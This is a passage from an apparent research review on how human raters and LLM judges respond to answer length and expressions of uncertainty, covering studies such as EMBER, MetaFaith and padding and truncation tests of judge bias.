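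Laypeople have particular reason to rely on such cues. *Style Over Substance* (2023) reports an experiment that compared crowdworkers with experts, using answers that differed in length and number of factual errors. The results are given as Elo scores, which are ratings calculated from wins and losses. When crowdworkers judged accuracy, short correct answers scored 963 and short answers with several major errors scored 955. With a gap that small, the correct answer would win only about 51% of the time, and raters who can't tell the two apart have to choose on some other basis.

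### The cost of reading

Extra words also take time and attention. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) looks at what students wrote after each reply from a language model tutor. Students showed the least understanding, and most often became confused again, after the longest quarter of replies. The study didn't vary length experimentally, so the tutor may have written more when a student was already struggling. But students showed better understanding after replies with more concrete elaboration, even after the analysis accounted for length. Detail may therefore help a student even when length doesn't, and a rater who complains about a long answer may not object to the detail in it.

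People who look for faults in a text seem to agree more about verbosity. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), annotators marked passages that struck them as "slop", a slang term for low-quality AI writing. They all treated verbosity as a core sign of slop, but gave different weight to factuality, bias and coherence. The texts included news articles, so the difference from PRISM may partly reflect the material. The task may also matter, because someone looking for bad writing is likely to notice unnecessary sentences, while someone scoring an answer to their own question may welcome the extra information.

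### Experts, laypeople and completeness

A rater has to know a subject to notice what an answer leaves out. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history, to choose between paragraph-length answers written by Reddit users or by GPT-3, an early language model. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and wrote a paragraph explaining their choice. Xu and colleagues compared 50 of these explanations with 50 that crowdworkers had written for WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project.

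Experts gave completeness as a decisive reason 12 times and crowdworkers 6 times. Crowdworkers were far more likely to cite conciseness and specific details. One expert compared two answers about why people go bald on top but keep hair at the sides. The expert rejected one answer for covering only one theory and added that both had missed genetics. A crowdworker could easily have preferred the rejected answer for its conciseness.

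The two groups judged different questions, which weakens the comparison. The experts' explanations were also about three times as long, which left more room to mention any given reason. A difference of 12 against 6 could also arise by chance in samples of this size. The gap in how often they mentioned factuality, 36 times against 20, is less likely to be due to chance. Both groups cited ease of understanding equally often, and it was the most common decisive reason for each.

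In *Style Over Substance*, experts judging helpfulness also favoured longer answers more strongly than crowdworkers did. Both studies used models that are now old, but the difference arises because experts can see what an answer is missing, which doesn't depend on the model.

Expertise doesn't always make people want longer answers, though. The experts in these studies were grading answers for someone else, while the expert in the Singapore example was reading for their own use and didn't need the arithmetic. So the same person could want more detail when grading than when using a chatbot at work, although neither study tested experts as users.

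Experts also disagree with one another. Xu and colleagues measured agreement within fields using Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa that works for more than two raters, and found values from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. They attribute the disagreements to experts valuing different properties of an answer rather than to mistakes.

### What the answer is for

How much detail people want also depends on what they plan to do with the answer. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, interviewed people as they asked chatbots about their own health. In one study, participants tried a chatbot that asked for more context and a standard model that gave longer answers. Six preferred the first, three the second, and one had no preference. Those who chose the standard model mostly said that their question didn't need narrowing down and that the model's answers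 were comprehensive. They tended to finish after one or two messages, so a single long answer may have replaced several rounds of questions for them.

Participants often scanned the longer answers for relevant parts, but when interviewers asked about length, they tended to say they valued it. A reader can like having the information available without wanting to read all of it now. The study can show that such preferences exist, but it had too few participants to establish how common they are.

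### Raters who do not finish the answer

Two raters may also disagree because they read different amounts of the text. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text so that raters had to move the mouse over the words to read them. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs of answers. They rarely skipped words at the start of an answer but skipped more and more towards the end, especially in the answer they rejected. De Langis and colleagues suspect that raters often recognize the worse answer early and stop reading it. A rater could also reject an answer because they never reached its best part.

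However, partial reading didn't explain why raters disagreed. Pairs of raters who agreed had read 58% of the words on average, and pairs who disagreed had read 57%. This makes sense if most people skip the same parts, since two raters who both ignore the ending will miss the same error and can still agree. The method probably made skipping more tempting, because uncovering the text with a mouse is slow, but de Langis and colleagues also left out the longest tenth of the items, which may have reduced skipping.

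*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) tracked reading in a more natural setting, using webcams to estimate where 59 crowdworkers were looking. With short answers, people quickly reached the end and went back over what they had read. With long ones, they spent more of their time on the early part. Some read steadily to the end, and others barely read the answer. The real share of people who barely read may be higher, because the researchers removed 24 of the original 83 workers, partly based on how much of the text they had looked at.

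Reading only part of an answer can raise or lower its rating. One rater may credit an answer for completeness just because it is long. Another may stop halfway and miss the fact that makes it the better answer. Raters are especially likely to miss caveats and clarifying questions that come at the end.

Sayres and colleagues saw this happen with clarifying questions. In their first study, all ten participants replied to a chatbot that only asked questions for the first few turns. In the second, the chatbot also gave immediate answers, and only one participant in ten directly answered its questions. Participants said they hadn't always noticed the questions or thought them essential, and one took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". Sayres and colleagues attribute this largely to long answers in which the questions had no fixed place. When they later trained the chatbot to ask questions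 in a consistent format and displayed them separately from the answer, participants began replying to them again.

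## Why raters differ over expressed uncertainty

Whether a hedge helps or hurts an answer's rating depends on what the project asks its raters. For example, if a project asks in January whether the short plain and short hedged answers about Singapore are correct, a rater whose reference is "5 a.m." passes both. If it asks which is better, the same rater may choose the plain one because it is quicker to read. If it asks whether they would rely on each answer, they may act on the plain one at once but check a calendar after reading the hedged one. Checking wastes a minute in January, but in July it keeps them from being an hour off.

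Researchers who study how people use machines distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a choice. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that records of conversations show what users say next but little about what they believe or go on to do. Preference labels have the same limitation. A rater's choice of the plain answer doesn't show whether they would have relied on it and phoned Singapore.

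### Judging whether an answer is correct

A rater who can't check an answer may treat a hedge as evidence that the answer is wrong. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person tells an AI model which piece to place but can't see which one it picks. They showed 210 people in the UK these conversations up to one of the model's messages. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely the model was to have picked the right piece and how confident it sounded, and said whether they would accept the move. Every group judged the same placements but saw different messages or, in one case, the board itself.

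Poelitz and colleagues showed one group messages with a hedge added wherever the model's own estimate of its uncertainty was high. Thirteen of the hedged placements were correct. Participants rated these 59 for correctness on average, against 82 in a group that read the same messages without hedges. They also rated the model as sounding much less confident (35 against 88). The hedges lowered ratings of correct answers, but participants apparently didn't treat sounding unsure as the same thing as being wrong. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because there were only 13 such placements.

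Much depends on whether raters can check the answer themselves. People who could see the board accepted 30% of the wrong placements and 65% of the right ones, compared with 78% and 79% for people who had only the original messages. Both groups thought the model sounded about equally confident, so those who saw the board were judging the move by what they could see. Similarly, "probably" in an answer about the time in Singapore may be very useful to a rater who doesn't know the time, but it is no use to one who does.

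Raters who have evidence to hand can still judge wrongly, though. In an experiment in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged claims using model explanations, retrieved passages or both. When they were wrong, their average confidence was still above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rater who has forgotten about daylight saving time may be similarly confident that the caveat is needless.

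In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people how confident they were in a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions. Longer explanations raised readers' confidence even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. The length of a hedged answer may therefore raise a reader's confidence while the hedge lowers it. When Steyvers and colleagues changed the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, readers' confidence moved closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

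The content of the extra words probably matters too. In one version of the puzzle study, Poelitz and colleagues added a precise description of the piece the model had chosen, lengthening the messages by only about five words. Acceptance of wrong moves fell from 78% to 57%, while acceptance of right ones stayed at 79%. Participants could compare the description with the instruction and notice a mismatch. The working in the long plain answer about Singapore is harder to check. Its statement that San Francisco is eight hours behind Coordinated Universal Time would be false in July, but a reader who didn't know that would probably find that the statement made the answer more convincing.

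### Choosing between answers

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for hedges and *strengtheners* in four preference datasets that developers had used to train an open reward model. Strengtheners are phrases that signal certainty, such as "I'm certain it's".

| | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |
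| Contains a strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% |

In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than text with a strengthener. They also chose plain text 9% more often than text with a strengthener. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people are biased against uncertainty, and the reward model gave hedged answers its lowest scores. But the preference is slight. If a dataset has equal numbers of chosen and rejected texts, these figures mean that raters chose about 47% of the hedged texts and 48% of those with a strengthener.

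The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the hedge from the quality of the answer. A model may hedge more when it is more likely to be wrong, so raters may be rejecting the weaker answer. When Zhou and colleagues had nine models answer multiple-choice questions, mostly with prompts designed to elicit expressions of certainty or uncertainty, 32% of the hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of those with a strengthener. These answers weren't from the preference datasets, but if the same pattern holds there, a rater who picked correct answers would choose fewer hedged ones without disliking hedges.

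In more recent experiments, raters judge the hedging itself. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts meant to make models sound as sure as they are, which it calls *faithful* expression. How sure a model was got estimated from how consistent its answers were when it was asked the same question many times. Raters compared answers written under these prompts with answers from models that had only a simple instruction to express uncertainty. They were told to disregard correctness and length, and to pick the version that conveyed its uncertainty in the more helpful, informative and reliable way. Leaving out ties, they picked the MetaFaith version 83% of the time. Their agreement was 0.89 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does.

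A follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026), tested style more directly. The researchers trained models to attach a confidence score to each sentence, then had another model turn the scores into varied hedges suited to the reader. Raters compared the results with those of an earlier training method that tended to repeat the same phrases. With ties again excluded, they favoured the new hedges in 98% of comparisons for both diversity and naturalness, 96% for fit with the context and 95% for helpfulness. Agreement was 0.93. The four results are so similar that raters may have formed one overall impression and applied it to every criterion.

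These values of around 0.9 are far above the "fair" agreement on general preferences in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Specific instructions probably explain some of the gap, and physicians also split least often over criteria about hedging. But the two systems in each comparison may have been easier to tell apart. The raters also saw three candidate answers from each system. If the three contradicted one another, raters could tell that the model was unsure and that a hedge was justified. Someone who sees a single answer has no such clue. Both systems in each experiment expressed uncertainty, so the results show how people like a model to express doubt, but not whether they would have preferred a plain answer.

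### Deciding whether to rely on an answer

Zhou and colleagues tested reliance with a trivia game about the capitals of little-known countries. In the first version, 25 players saw only the opening words of an AI agent's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the agent or look the answer up later. Players relied on nearly 90% of answers that opened with a strengthener, and chose to look up about 90% of those that opened with a hedge. They relied on answers with plain openings, such as "The answer is", about as often as on those with strengtheners.

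Readers therefore took the absence of a hedge as a sign of certainty, but models often leave hedges out. Without special instructions, the models Liu and colleagues tested for *MetaFaith* sounded almost fully certain even when their answers varied widely between attempts. Newer models still have this problem. In the 2026 follow-up, even with MetaFaith prompts, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70 for faithful wording, where 1 is perfect.

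A hedge also reduced reliance far more than it reduced preference. Reliance fell from about 90% to 10%, while raters in the preference datasets were only 9% less likely to choose a text with a hedge. Players in this version of the game saw only the phrase, so the effect would probably be smaller with a full answer. Still, a rater who barely minds a hedge when choosing between two answers might rely on an answer much less because of it.

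In later versions, players saw Marvin's whole answer and got feedback for 50 rounds. Half the answers were wrong. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. When Marvin hedged only wrong answers and used strengtheners only for right ones, players learned the pattern quickly, and after about 20 rounds they relied on 99% of the answers with strengtheners and about 1% of the hedged ones.

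Another group of 25 played with a Marvin that used strengtheners with five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds, and then used both kinds of phrase accurately. These players made the right decision 76% of the time while the wording was misleading, and only 86% afterwards. For a third group, Marvin hedged five right answers early on. These players did worse at first, making the right decision 66% of the time, but then recovered to 98%.

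Zhou and colleagues describe the second group as relying too much on confident answers in the early rounds. Given the scoring, this seems to have been a sensible bet. Two-thirds of the confident answers were right, so relying on one gained a third of a point on average, while looking up the answer gained nothing. The later rounds are stronger evidence of harm, because 30 rounds of accurate wording did not fully undo the effect of five confident mistakes. Zhou and colleagues removed the worst-performing fifth of participants to exclude people who weren't trying, so other users may learn more slowly.

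### What a mistake costs

In the trivia game, a wrong answer costs as much as a right one gains, so relying on an answer pays if it has more than a 50% chance of being right. Suppose instead that a mistake costs L times as much as a right answer gains, and that looking it up still costs nothing. If p is the chance that the answer is right, relying on it pays when

p > L / (L + 1)

The threshold is 50% when L = 1 and 90% when L = 9, so two people who both take "probably" to mean 70% can still want different answers. Someone curious about the time in Singapore can accept 5 a.m., and for them the hedge is just an extra word. Someone with a filing deadline there has to check, and would be worse off if the model had left the hedge out.

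Zhou and colleagues recommend that models meet a higher standard before using confident wording in critical tasks than in entertainment, but they didn't test how stakes change people's ratings. Liu and colleagues (2026) asked raters to imagine a student preparing for a general knowledge exam, a doctoral researcher checking facts for a paper, and a consultant advising clients on sensitive topics. Each imagined reader came with different questions, so the results don't isolate the effect of stakes.

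### What readers take "probably" to mean

Readers can also attach different probabilities to the same word. If one reads "probably" as 60% and another reads it as 90%, the first will check an answer that the second acts on, even if a mistake would harm them equally. Zhou and colleagues saw signs of this in their game. Players mostly agreed on how to treat clear hedges, but only some relied on phrases that fell between certainty and doubt.

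Developers can choose hedges based on how much confidence people say they convey. Liu and colleagues used collections of such ratings for common hedges in their 2026 study. An average rating is a reasonable guide for a system with many users, but it will mislead anyone who reads a phrase very differently. A stated probability avoids the ambiguity of words, though Zhou and colleagues note that users find numerical confidence hard to interpret too.

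A hedge may reflect habit or politeness rather than doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review that draws on linguistics, describes how people's expressions of uncertainty also depend on their speaking habits and on social hierarchy. A reader who is used to junior staff softening what they tell a manager may treat a model's "I think" as politeness and ignore it, while another reader may take it as a warning.

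Zhou and colleagues cite research showing that hedging differs across languages and cultures. There is little evidence on how those differences affect ratings of model answers, because experiments have mostly used narrow groups. The trivia game's players all lived in the United States, the puzzle study's participants all lived in the UK, and both studies were in English. The 90% reliance figures could be quite different elsewhere.

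### Where the hedge falls

A hedge is most useful when it marks a wrong answer. In one version of the puzzle study, Poelitz and colleagues used the correct solution to hedge about half of the wrong placements. In another, they placed hedges based on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty. The table shows how many placements people accepted in each version and in a group that read the same messages without hedges.

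| What determined the hedges | Placement | Accepted without hedges in the messages | Accepted with hedges in some messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answers | Wrong, hedged | 59% | 34% |
| | Wrong, not hedged | 51% | 37% |
| | Right, not hedged | 79% | 74% |
| The model's uncertainty | Wrong, hedged | 57% | 41% |
| | Wrong, not hedged | 56% | 62% |
| | Right, hedged | 87% | 49% |
| | Right, not hedged | 69% | 72% |

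Hedges used only on wrong placements cut acceptance of the placements they marked from 59% to 34%. Messages in the three groups differed by only about two words on average, so length doesn't explain the result. Acceptance of right placements, none of which carried a hedge, fell from 79% to 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. This shows only that hedging some messages did little to reduce acceptance of the others.

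When the hedges followed the model's uncertainty, some were attached to correct placements, and acceptance of those fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of hedged wrong placements fell from 57% to 41%, which was not a statistically significant drop. About 69% of the hedges were on wrong placements, barely better than random, since 64% of all placements were wrong. The messages came from GPT-4.1, but in separate tests on the puzzle, uncertainty estimates from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 were also weak predictors of those models' errors.

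A hedge can also be more or less specific about what is in doubt. The long hedged answer about Singapore gives the missing date as the reason for doubt and includes both possible hours, so the reader knows what to check. A reader told only "I may be wrong about any of this" has to work that out. This is harder in a longer answer, because the reader has to find the uncertain part before evaluating it and deciding what to do. *U-Lens* (2026) examines how software could help readers with these steps.

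Greater precision doesn't always help, however. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment that compared uncertainty information for individual tokens (words or parts of words), for relations, and for the whole output. Token-level information made people agree with the AI more often, apparently without making them better at spotting its errors. Relation-level information led them to click fewer links and run fewer web searches. Perhaps people assumed that anything without a warning was reliable, much as Zhou and colleagues' players treated plain statements as certain. Information about the whole output lowered people's confidence in their own final answers, so less precise information has drawbacks too.

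### The case for plain answers and the case for hedged ones

People who favour unhedged answers can point out that users want answers they can use. Hedges take time to read, and if a model hedges everything, its hedges don't show users which answers to check. Defenders of hedging reply that readers take an unhedged answer as certain, so if the model has reason for doubt, leaving it out encourages them to rely on the answer more than they should.

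As a rough illustration of the dispute, suppose that a model gives 100 answers, 80 of them right. Suppose also that readers rely on 90% of plain answers and 10% of hedged ones, like the players who saw only Marvin's opening words.

| Which answers the model hedges | Right answers relied on | Wrong answers relied on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 18 |
| All | 8 | 2 |
| Half, at random | 40 | 10 |
| Half of the wrong ones only | 72 | 10 |

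Hedging everything prevents most mistakes, but readers then look up nearly every answer, so the model saves them little work. Random hedging leaves readers relying on as many wrong answers as accurate hedging does, and it also stops them from relying on 32 right ones. The case for hedging therefore depends on how well a model can tell when it is likely to be wrong, and the puzzle study shows that it can't always tell.

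When a model is poor at detecting its own errors, the relative harm of needless hedging and false confidence matters more. In the early rounds of the trivia game, needless hedges did more harm than false confidence, but players fully recovered from the hedges. This is some reason to prefer hedging when people will use a model for a long time, and a weaker reason when they will ask it only one question.

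A rater who sees one answer can't tell whether the model hedges accurately or at random, because judging that requires a record of many answers. Raters have good reason to mark "probably" down if they have mostly used models that hedge everything, and to reward it if they have acted on a confident wrong answer.

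## How language models acting as judges treat length and hedging

To get a verdict from an LLM judge, a developer fills a template with instructions, the user's question and one or two answers. The judge generates a text reply, and a program extracts the verdict from it. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a typical template, with instructions to be impartial, explain the judgment, and finish with a code for the first answer, the second answer or a tie. In the paper's example, the judge compared two travel blog posts about Hawaii, praised both, and chose the second because it was more detailed.

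Judges sometimes favour whichever answer comes first, so researchers often run each pair twice, reversing the order the second time. Saito and colleagues counted a pair as a draw if the two runs gave different results. A draw can therefore mean that the judge's choice changed with the order, rather than that it rated the answers equally.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a judge also has to settle on one interpretation of its criteria, even when people legitimately interpret them in several ways. Four human raters who understand "helpful" differently can give four different ratings, whereas the judge gives one and will probably apply the same interpretation if it is run again.

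### Why agreement with people is not enough

Developers usually check a judge by counting how often it matches human labels. Suppose four people rate 100 pairs of answers, agree on 60, and split three to one on the other 40. A judge that always picks the majority's choice will match the majority label every time and will match a randomly chosen rater 90% of the time. If the outvoted rater always preferred the shorter answer, the judge picked the longer one in all 40 split pairs, but neither agreement rate shows this.

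Scoring judges by their agreement with human labels can even favour a judge that rarely calls a tie. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared five judges with human labels on 400 pairs from MT-Bench, of which humans had labelled 97 (24%) as ties. With a simple prompt, four of the judges called ties on only 3 to 4% of pairs, so they could match the human labels on at most about 80%. They matched 63.5% to 66.0%.

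The fifth judge, Claude Sonnet 4, called about as many ties as people did but agreed with them least often, at 58.0%, probably because it called many ties on pairs where people preferred one answer. When Soumik had it reason step by step before deciding, its ties fell from 98 to 14 and its agreement rose to 65.2%. A developer choosing between the two prompts by agreement alone would pick the one that makes the judge almost never call a tie.

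### Hedged answers in EMBER

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, tested whether hedges and strengtheners change a judge's verdict on otherwise identical answers. Their benchmark, EMBER, has two parts. The first contains 2,000 answers to trivia and search questions. GPT-4 and New Bing wrote the answers, and people had already marked each one right or wrong. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o add a strengthener to one copy of each answer and a hedge to another, and left a third copy plain. They drew the phrases from the 20 most common strengtheners and 20 most common hedges in an earlier study of model outputs, in proportion to how often models used them. The judge saw the question, a reference answer and one copy, and had to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked if the copy was correct.

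A judge that has a reference answer doesn't need to use hedging as a clue to correctness, so it should accept hedged copies of answers as often as plain ones. The table shows the share of GPT-4's answers that each judge accepted as correct.

| Judge | Right answers, plain | Right answers, hedged | Wrong answers, plain | Wrong answers, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
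| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7% | 88.5% | 13.5% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

Every judge accepted answers less often when they were hedged, whether the answers were right or wrong. Hedging therefore helped the judges reject wrong answers, but only by making them stricter with right answers too. Strengtheners had a much smaller effect. GPT-4o accepted 91.2% of right answers that contained one, and Llama-3-8B accepted 90.1%.

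The figures for GPT-4-turbo come from the paper's breakdown by question set, because the main results appear to swap that judge's figures for right and wrong answers. Lee and colleagues describe GPT-4-turbo as favouring answers with hedges and strengtheners, but the breakdown shows that it mildly penalises hedges, as the other judges do. They also conclude that larger models are more robust, but GPT-4o is a clear exception. It lost 19 points on hedged right answers, while Llama-3-70B lost only 3. GPT-4o's loss was smaller on New Bing's right answers, where acceptance fell from 88.9% to 82.3%.

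Some of the hedges may have given a judge reason to answer "No". About a fifth of the hedges in EMBER are "I cannot provide a definitive answer", "I don't know" or "seems unlikely". The first two sound like abstentions, and the third can seem to deny the answer it accompanies.

#### The verdict switch rate

Lee and colleagues also report a *verdict switch rate*, the share of cases in which adding a phrase changes the judge's verdict in either direction. When Llama-3-8B judged GPT-4's right answers, hedges turned 47.3% of verdicts from right to wrong and 0.1% from wrong to right, a switch rate of 47.4%. Accuracy fell by the difference between the first two figures, 47.2 points.

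Accuracy alone can understate how much hedging affects a judge's verdicts. In EMBER's second part, a judge has to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 823 instructions. When Lee and colleagues hedged both answers, Llama-3-8B changed its verdict on 22.1% of pairs, but its accuracy rose by only 1.9 points because some changes corrected errors and others introduced them.

Hedging only one of the two answers had a clear direction:

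| Judge | Both plain | Only the correct answer hedged | Only the incorrect answer hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 94.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 95.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3% | 58.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 96.2% |

When the correct answer included a hedge, Llama-3-8B chose the incorrect answer more than half the time. GPT-4o lost only 5 points, so a judge that handles hedges badly in one task may handle them fairly well in another.

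These penalties can change which model wins a comparison. Lee and colleagues had Llama-3-70B judge a stronger GPT model against a weaker one, on instructions where both answers could be right or both wrong. The stronger model won 58.6% of comparisons when neither model hedged, but only 22.8% when the researchers added hedges to its answers. The judge's prompt for the benchmark's pairs does not allow it to call both answers good. If the same rule applied here, a hedge may often have been the only difference the judge could use to choose between two correct answers. Even so, a developer could make a model lose to a weaker rival just by teaching it to express doubt.

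#### How people did on the same task

For comparison, nine people each marked 100 answers from EMBER as right or wrong, using the reference. Three people saw the plain copies, three saw the copies with strengtheners and three saw the hedged ones. The first two groups were each 87.3% accurate and the third was 87.0% accurate, a difference of one judgement out of 300.

Lee and colleagues conclude that people, unlike LLM judges, base their judgments on correctness. The test was large enough to support this contrast with some LLM judges but not others. The measured effect of hedges on people's accuracy has a sampling error of at least 5 points either way. Across all right and wrong answers, hedges lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about 10 points, so people were almost certainly less affected than GPT-4o. Llama-3-70B's accuracy fell by only about 1 point, which a test of this size can't distinguish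 from no effect.

The result also applies only to checking an answer against a reference. In the puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues, people who could not check the moves did mark down hedged ones. The judges in EMBER penalized hedges even when they had the reference answer.

#### Attempts to fix the problem, and newer judges

Lee and colleagues tried adding to Llama-3-70B's prompt either a warning that expressions of certainty or doubt might be misleading or an instruction to reason before answering. They report that both changes made the judge more robust, but the results depend on the task. When only the correct answer in a pair contained a hedge, reasoning first cut the loss of accuracy from 16.5 points to 7.7. When the judge assessed GPT-4's correct answers to questions, reasoning first increased the loss from 3.0 points to 13.6, and the warning increased it to 4.3.

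All five judges are now old. A search of preprints found no repeat of EMBER on judges released in 2025 or 2026, so the size of the penalty in current judges is unknown. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) contains the closest newer test. It measures 12 biases, including one for length and apparently one for assertive wording, and reports that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet remain highly susceptible to several of them. Newer judges are therefore probably still affected by wording in general, but the test doesn't show how they treat a hedge on a correct answer.

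### Early comparisons of human and model length preferences

Saito and colleagues were among the first to compare judges' preferences about length with people's. They had GPT-4 judge pairs of conversations from a public dataset in which one person had already chosen the more helpful answer. GPT-4 usually agreed when the person had chosen the longer answer, but much less often when the person had chosen the shorter one. To express this as a number, they subtracted one error rate from the other:

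verbosity bias = error rate when the person chose the shorter answer − error rate when the person chose the longer answer

GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. A score of zero would mean that the judge matched both kinds of choice equally well.

However, a judge can have a verbosity bias above zero without favoring longer answers more than people do. Suppose that two raters each choose the longer answer 60% of the time, and that their choices on each pair are independent. If we treat the first rater's choices as correct, the second is wrong on 40% of the pairs where the first chose the longer answer and 60% of those where the first chose the shorter. The second rater's verbosity bias is therefore 0.20, even though both choose the longer answer equally often. The people in this dataset tended to prefer longer answers, so some of GPT-4's 0.328 may come from this effect.

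In another experiment, GPT-4 compared answers that a single model had written to the same creative prompts. When the lengths differed greatly, it almost always chose the longer answer. Saito and colleagues acknowledge that the longer answers may simply have been better. To separate the effects of length and quality, researchers have to change one while controlling the other.

### Padding and truncation

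Soumik did this with two sets of pairs. For the *padding* test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote answers to 50 questions and then expanded them without adding facts, from 64 words to 178 on average. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The padding score is the share of pairs in which the judge chooses the longer answer minus the share in which it chooses the shorter. A score of +0.40 could mean that the judge chose the longer answer in 70% of pairs and the shorter in 30%, or that it chose the longer in 40% and called the rest ties.

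The *truncation* test paired each of 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, with a copy cut off at the end of a sentence, about 40% of the way through. The longer answer is better because the copy leaves out part of the content.

| Judge | Padding score | Padding score with step-by-step reasoning | Correct choices on truncated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 100% |
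| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 100% |

The padding score is hard to interpret alone. A score near zero could come from a judge that recognizes padding, but also from one that chooses at random. A negative score could come from a judge that likes short answers even when they leave out something important. The truncation test tells these apart, as a few imaginary judges show:

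| What the judge does | Padding score | Correct choices on truncated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the longer answer | +1 | 100% |
| Always picks the shorter answer | −1 | 0% |
| Picks at random | 0 | 50% |
| Picks the more complete answer, or a tie if neither is | 0 | 100% |

Claude's perfect result on truncated pairs rules out a general preference for short answers. The truncation test is less informative about Llama and the two Gemini models, because a judge that liked length would also do well on it. Their padding scores, however, suggest that they give credit for length itself.

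These scores come from only 50 pairs, so sampling error can be as much as 0.27 either way, and Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs. In 16 of the pairs, the version meant to be longer came out shorter, so the longer answer was the original. The two Gemini judges may have favored the padding because Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote it. The truncated copies may also have been easy to spot, since an answer that stops abruptly is more obviously incomplete than one that leaves out a single important caveat.

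No people rated the padded pairs, so the test doesn't show whether the judges favor longer answers more than people do. The test counts the extra words as worthless, but the novice in the Singapore example would welcome an explanation with no new facts. Raters in PRISM also tended to score longer answers higher, so a judge with a padding score of +0.40 might match many of them better than a judge with a score of zero.

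Step-by-step reasoning moved GPT-4o from −0.04 to +0.26, so a judge's treatment of length can depend on its prompt as much as on the model. Any length correction for benchmark scores would need refitting when the prompt or the model changes.

### Pairs on which people split

Zhang and colleagues tested how an LLM judge handles diverging preferences. They used the judge prompt from Arena-Hard and counted how often the judge picked a winner instead of declaring a tie.

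| Human ratings of the pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverged, with strong preferences on each side | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge was as decisive about pairs that divided people as about pairs on which they agreed. It named a winner much less often when most raters had called a tie, so it responded to some signs that a pair was close. On HelpSteer2, it was slightly less decisive overall about pairs that divided people, but not about pairs where raters strongly preferred opposite answers.

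Zhang and colleagues argue that an ideal judge would declare a tie when readers disagree about which of two answers is better. That seems too strict when three out of four readers prefer the same answer, since the next reader will probably prefer it too. A tie would also be misleading when half the readers strongly prefer the long answer and the other half the short one, because none of them thinks the answers are equal. A developer can't tell from either a tie or a single winner that readers are divided. To show that, the judge would have to report something else, such as the predicted share of readers who prefer each answer.

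### Models that ask or abstain

If the judge consistently favours one side of such a split, it also favours models built to take that side. Zhang and colleagues tested this with underspecified requests, which a model can handle by covering several readings or by asking the user what they meant. Answers that covered several readings averaged 8.48 out of 10, and clarifying questions averaged 6.94. For the Singapore question, a judge with this preference would favour the long hedged answer, which gives both possible hours, over "What date do you mean?"

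The comparison didn't hold length constant. An answer that covers several readings of a prompt is almost always longer than a clarifying question, so the gap of 1.54 points may partly reflect a preference for length. A clarifying question is also useful because of the answer that follows it, but the judge scores only a single turn, before the user has replied.

Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. They used a reward model to find the 50 prompts most likely to divide raters, which they propose removing from such benchmarks. In six of these cases, one model asked for clarification, and it lost five times. Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the effect on a ranking could be noticeable. Suppose two models are equally good, except that one asks for clarification on the 10 unclear prompts in a benchmark of 100. If it wins half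 of the other 90 comparisons and one in six of those 10, its win rate is 46.7% instead of 50%.

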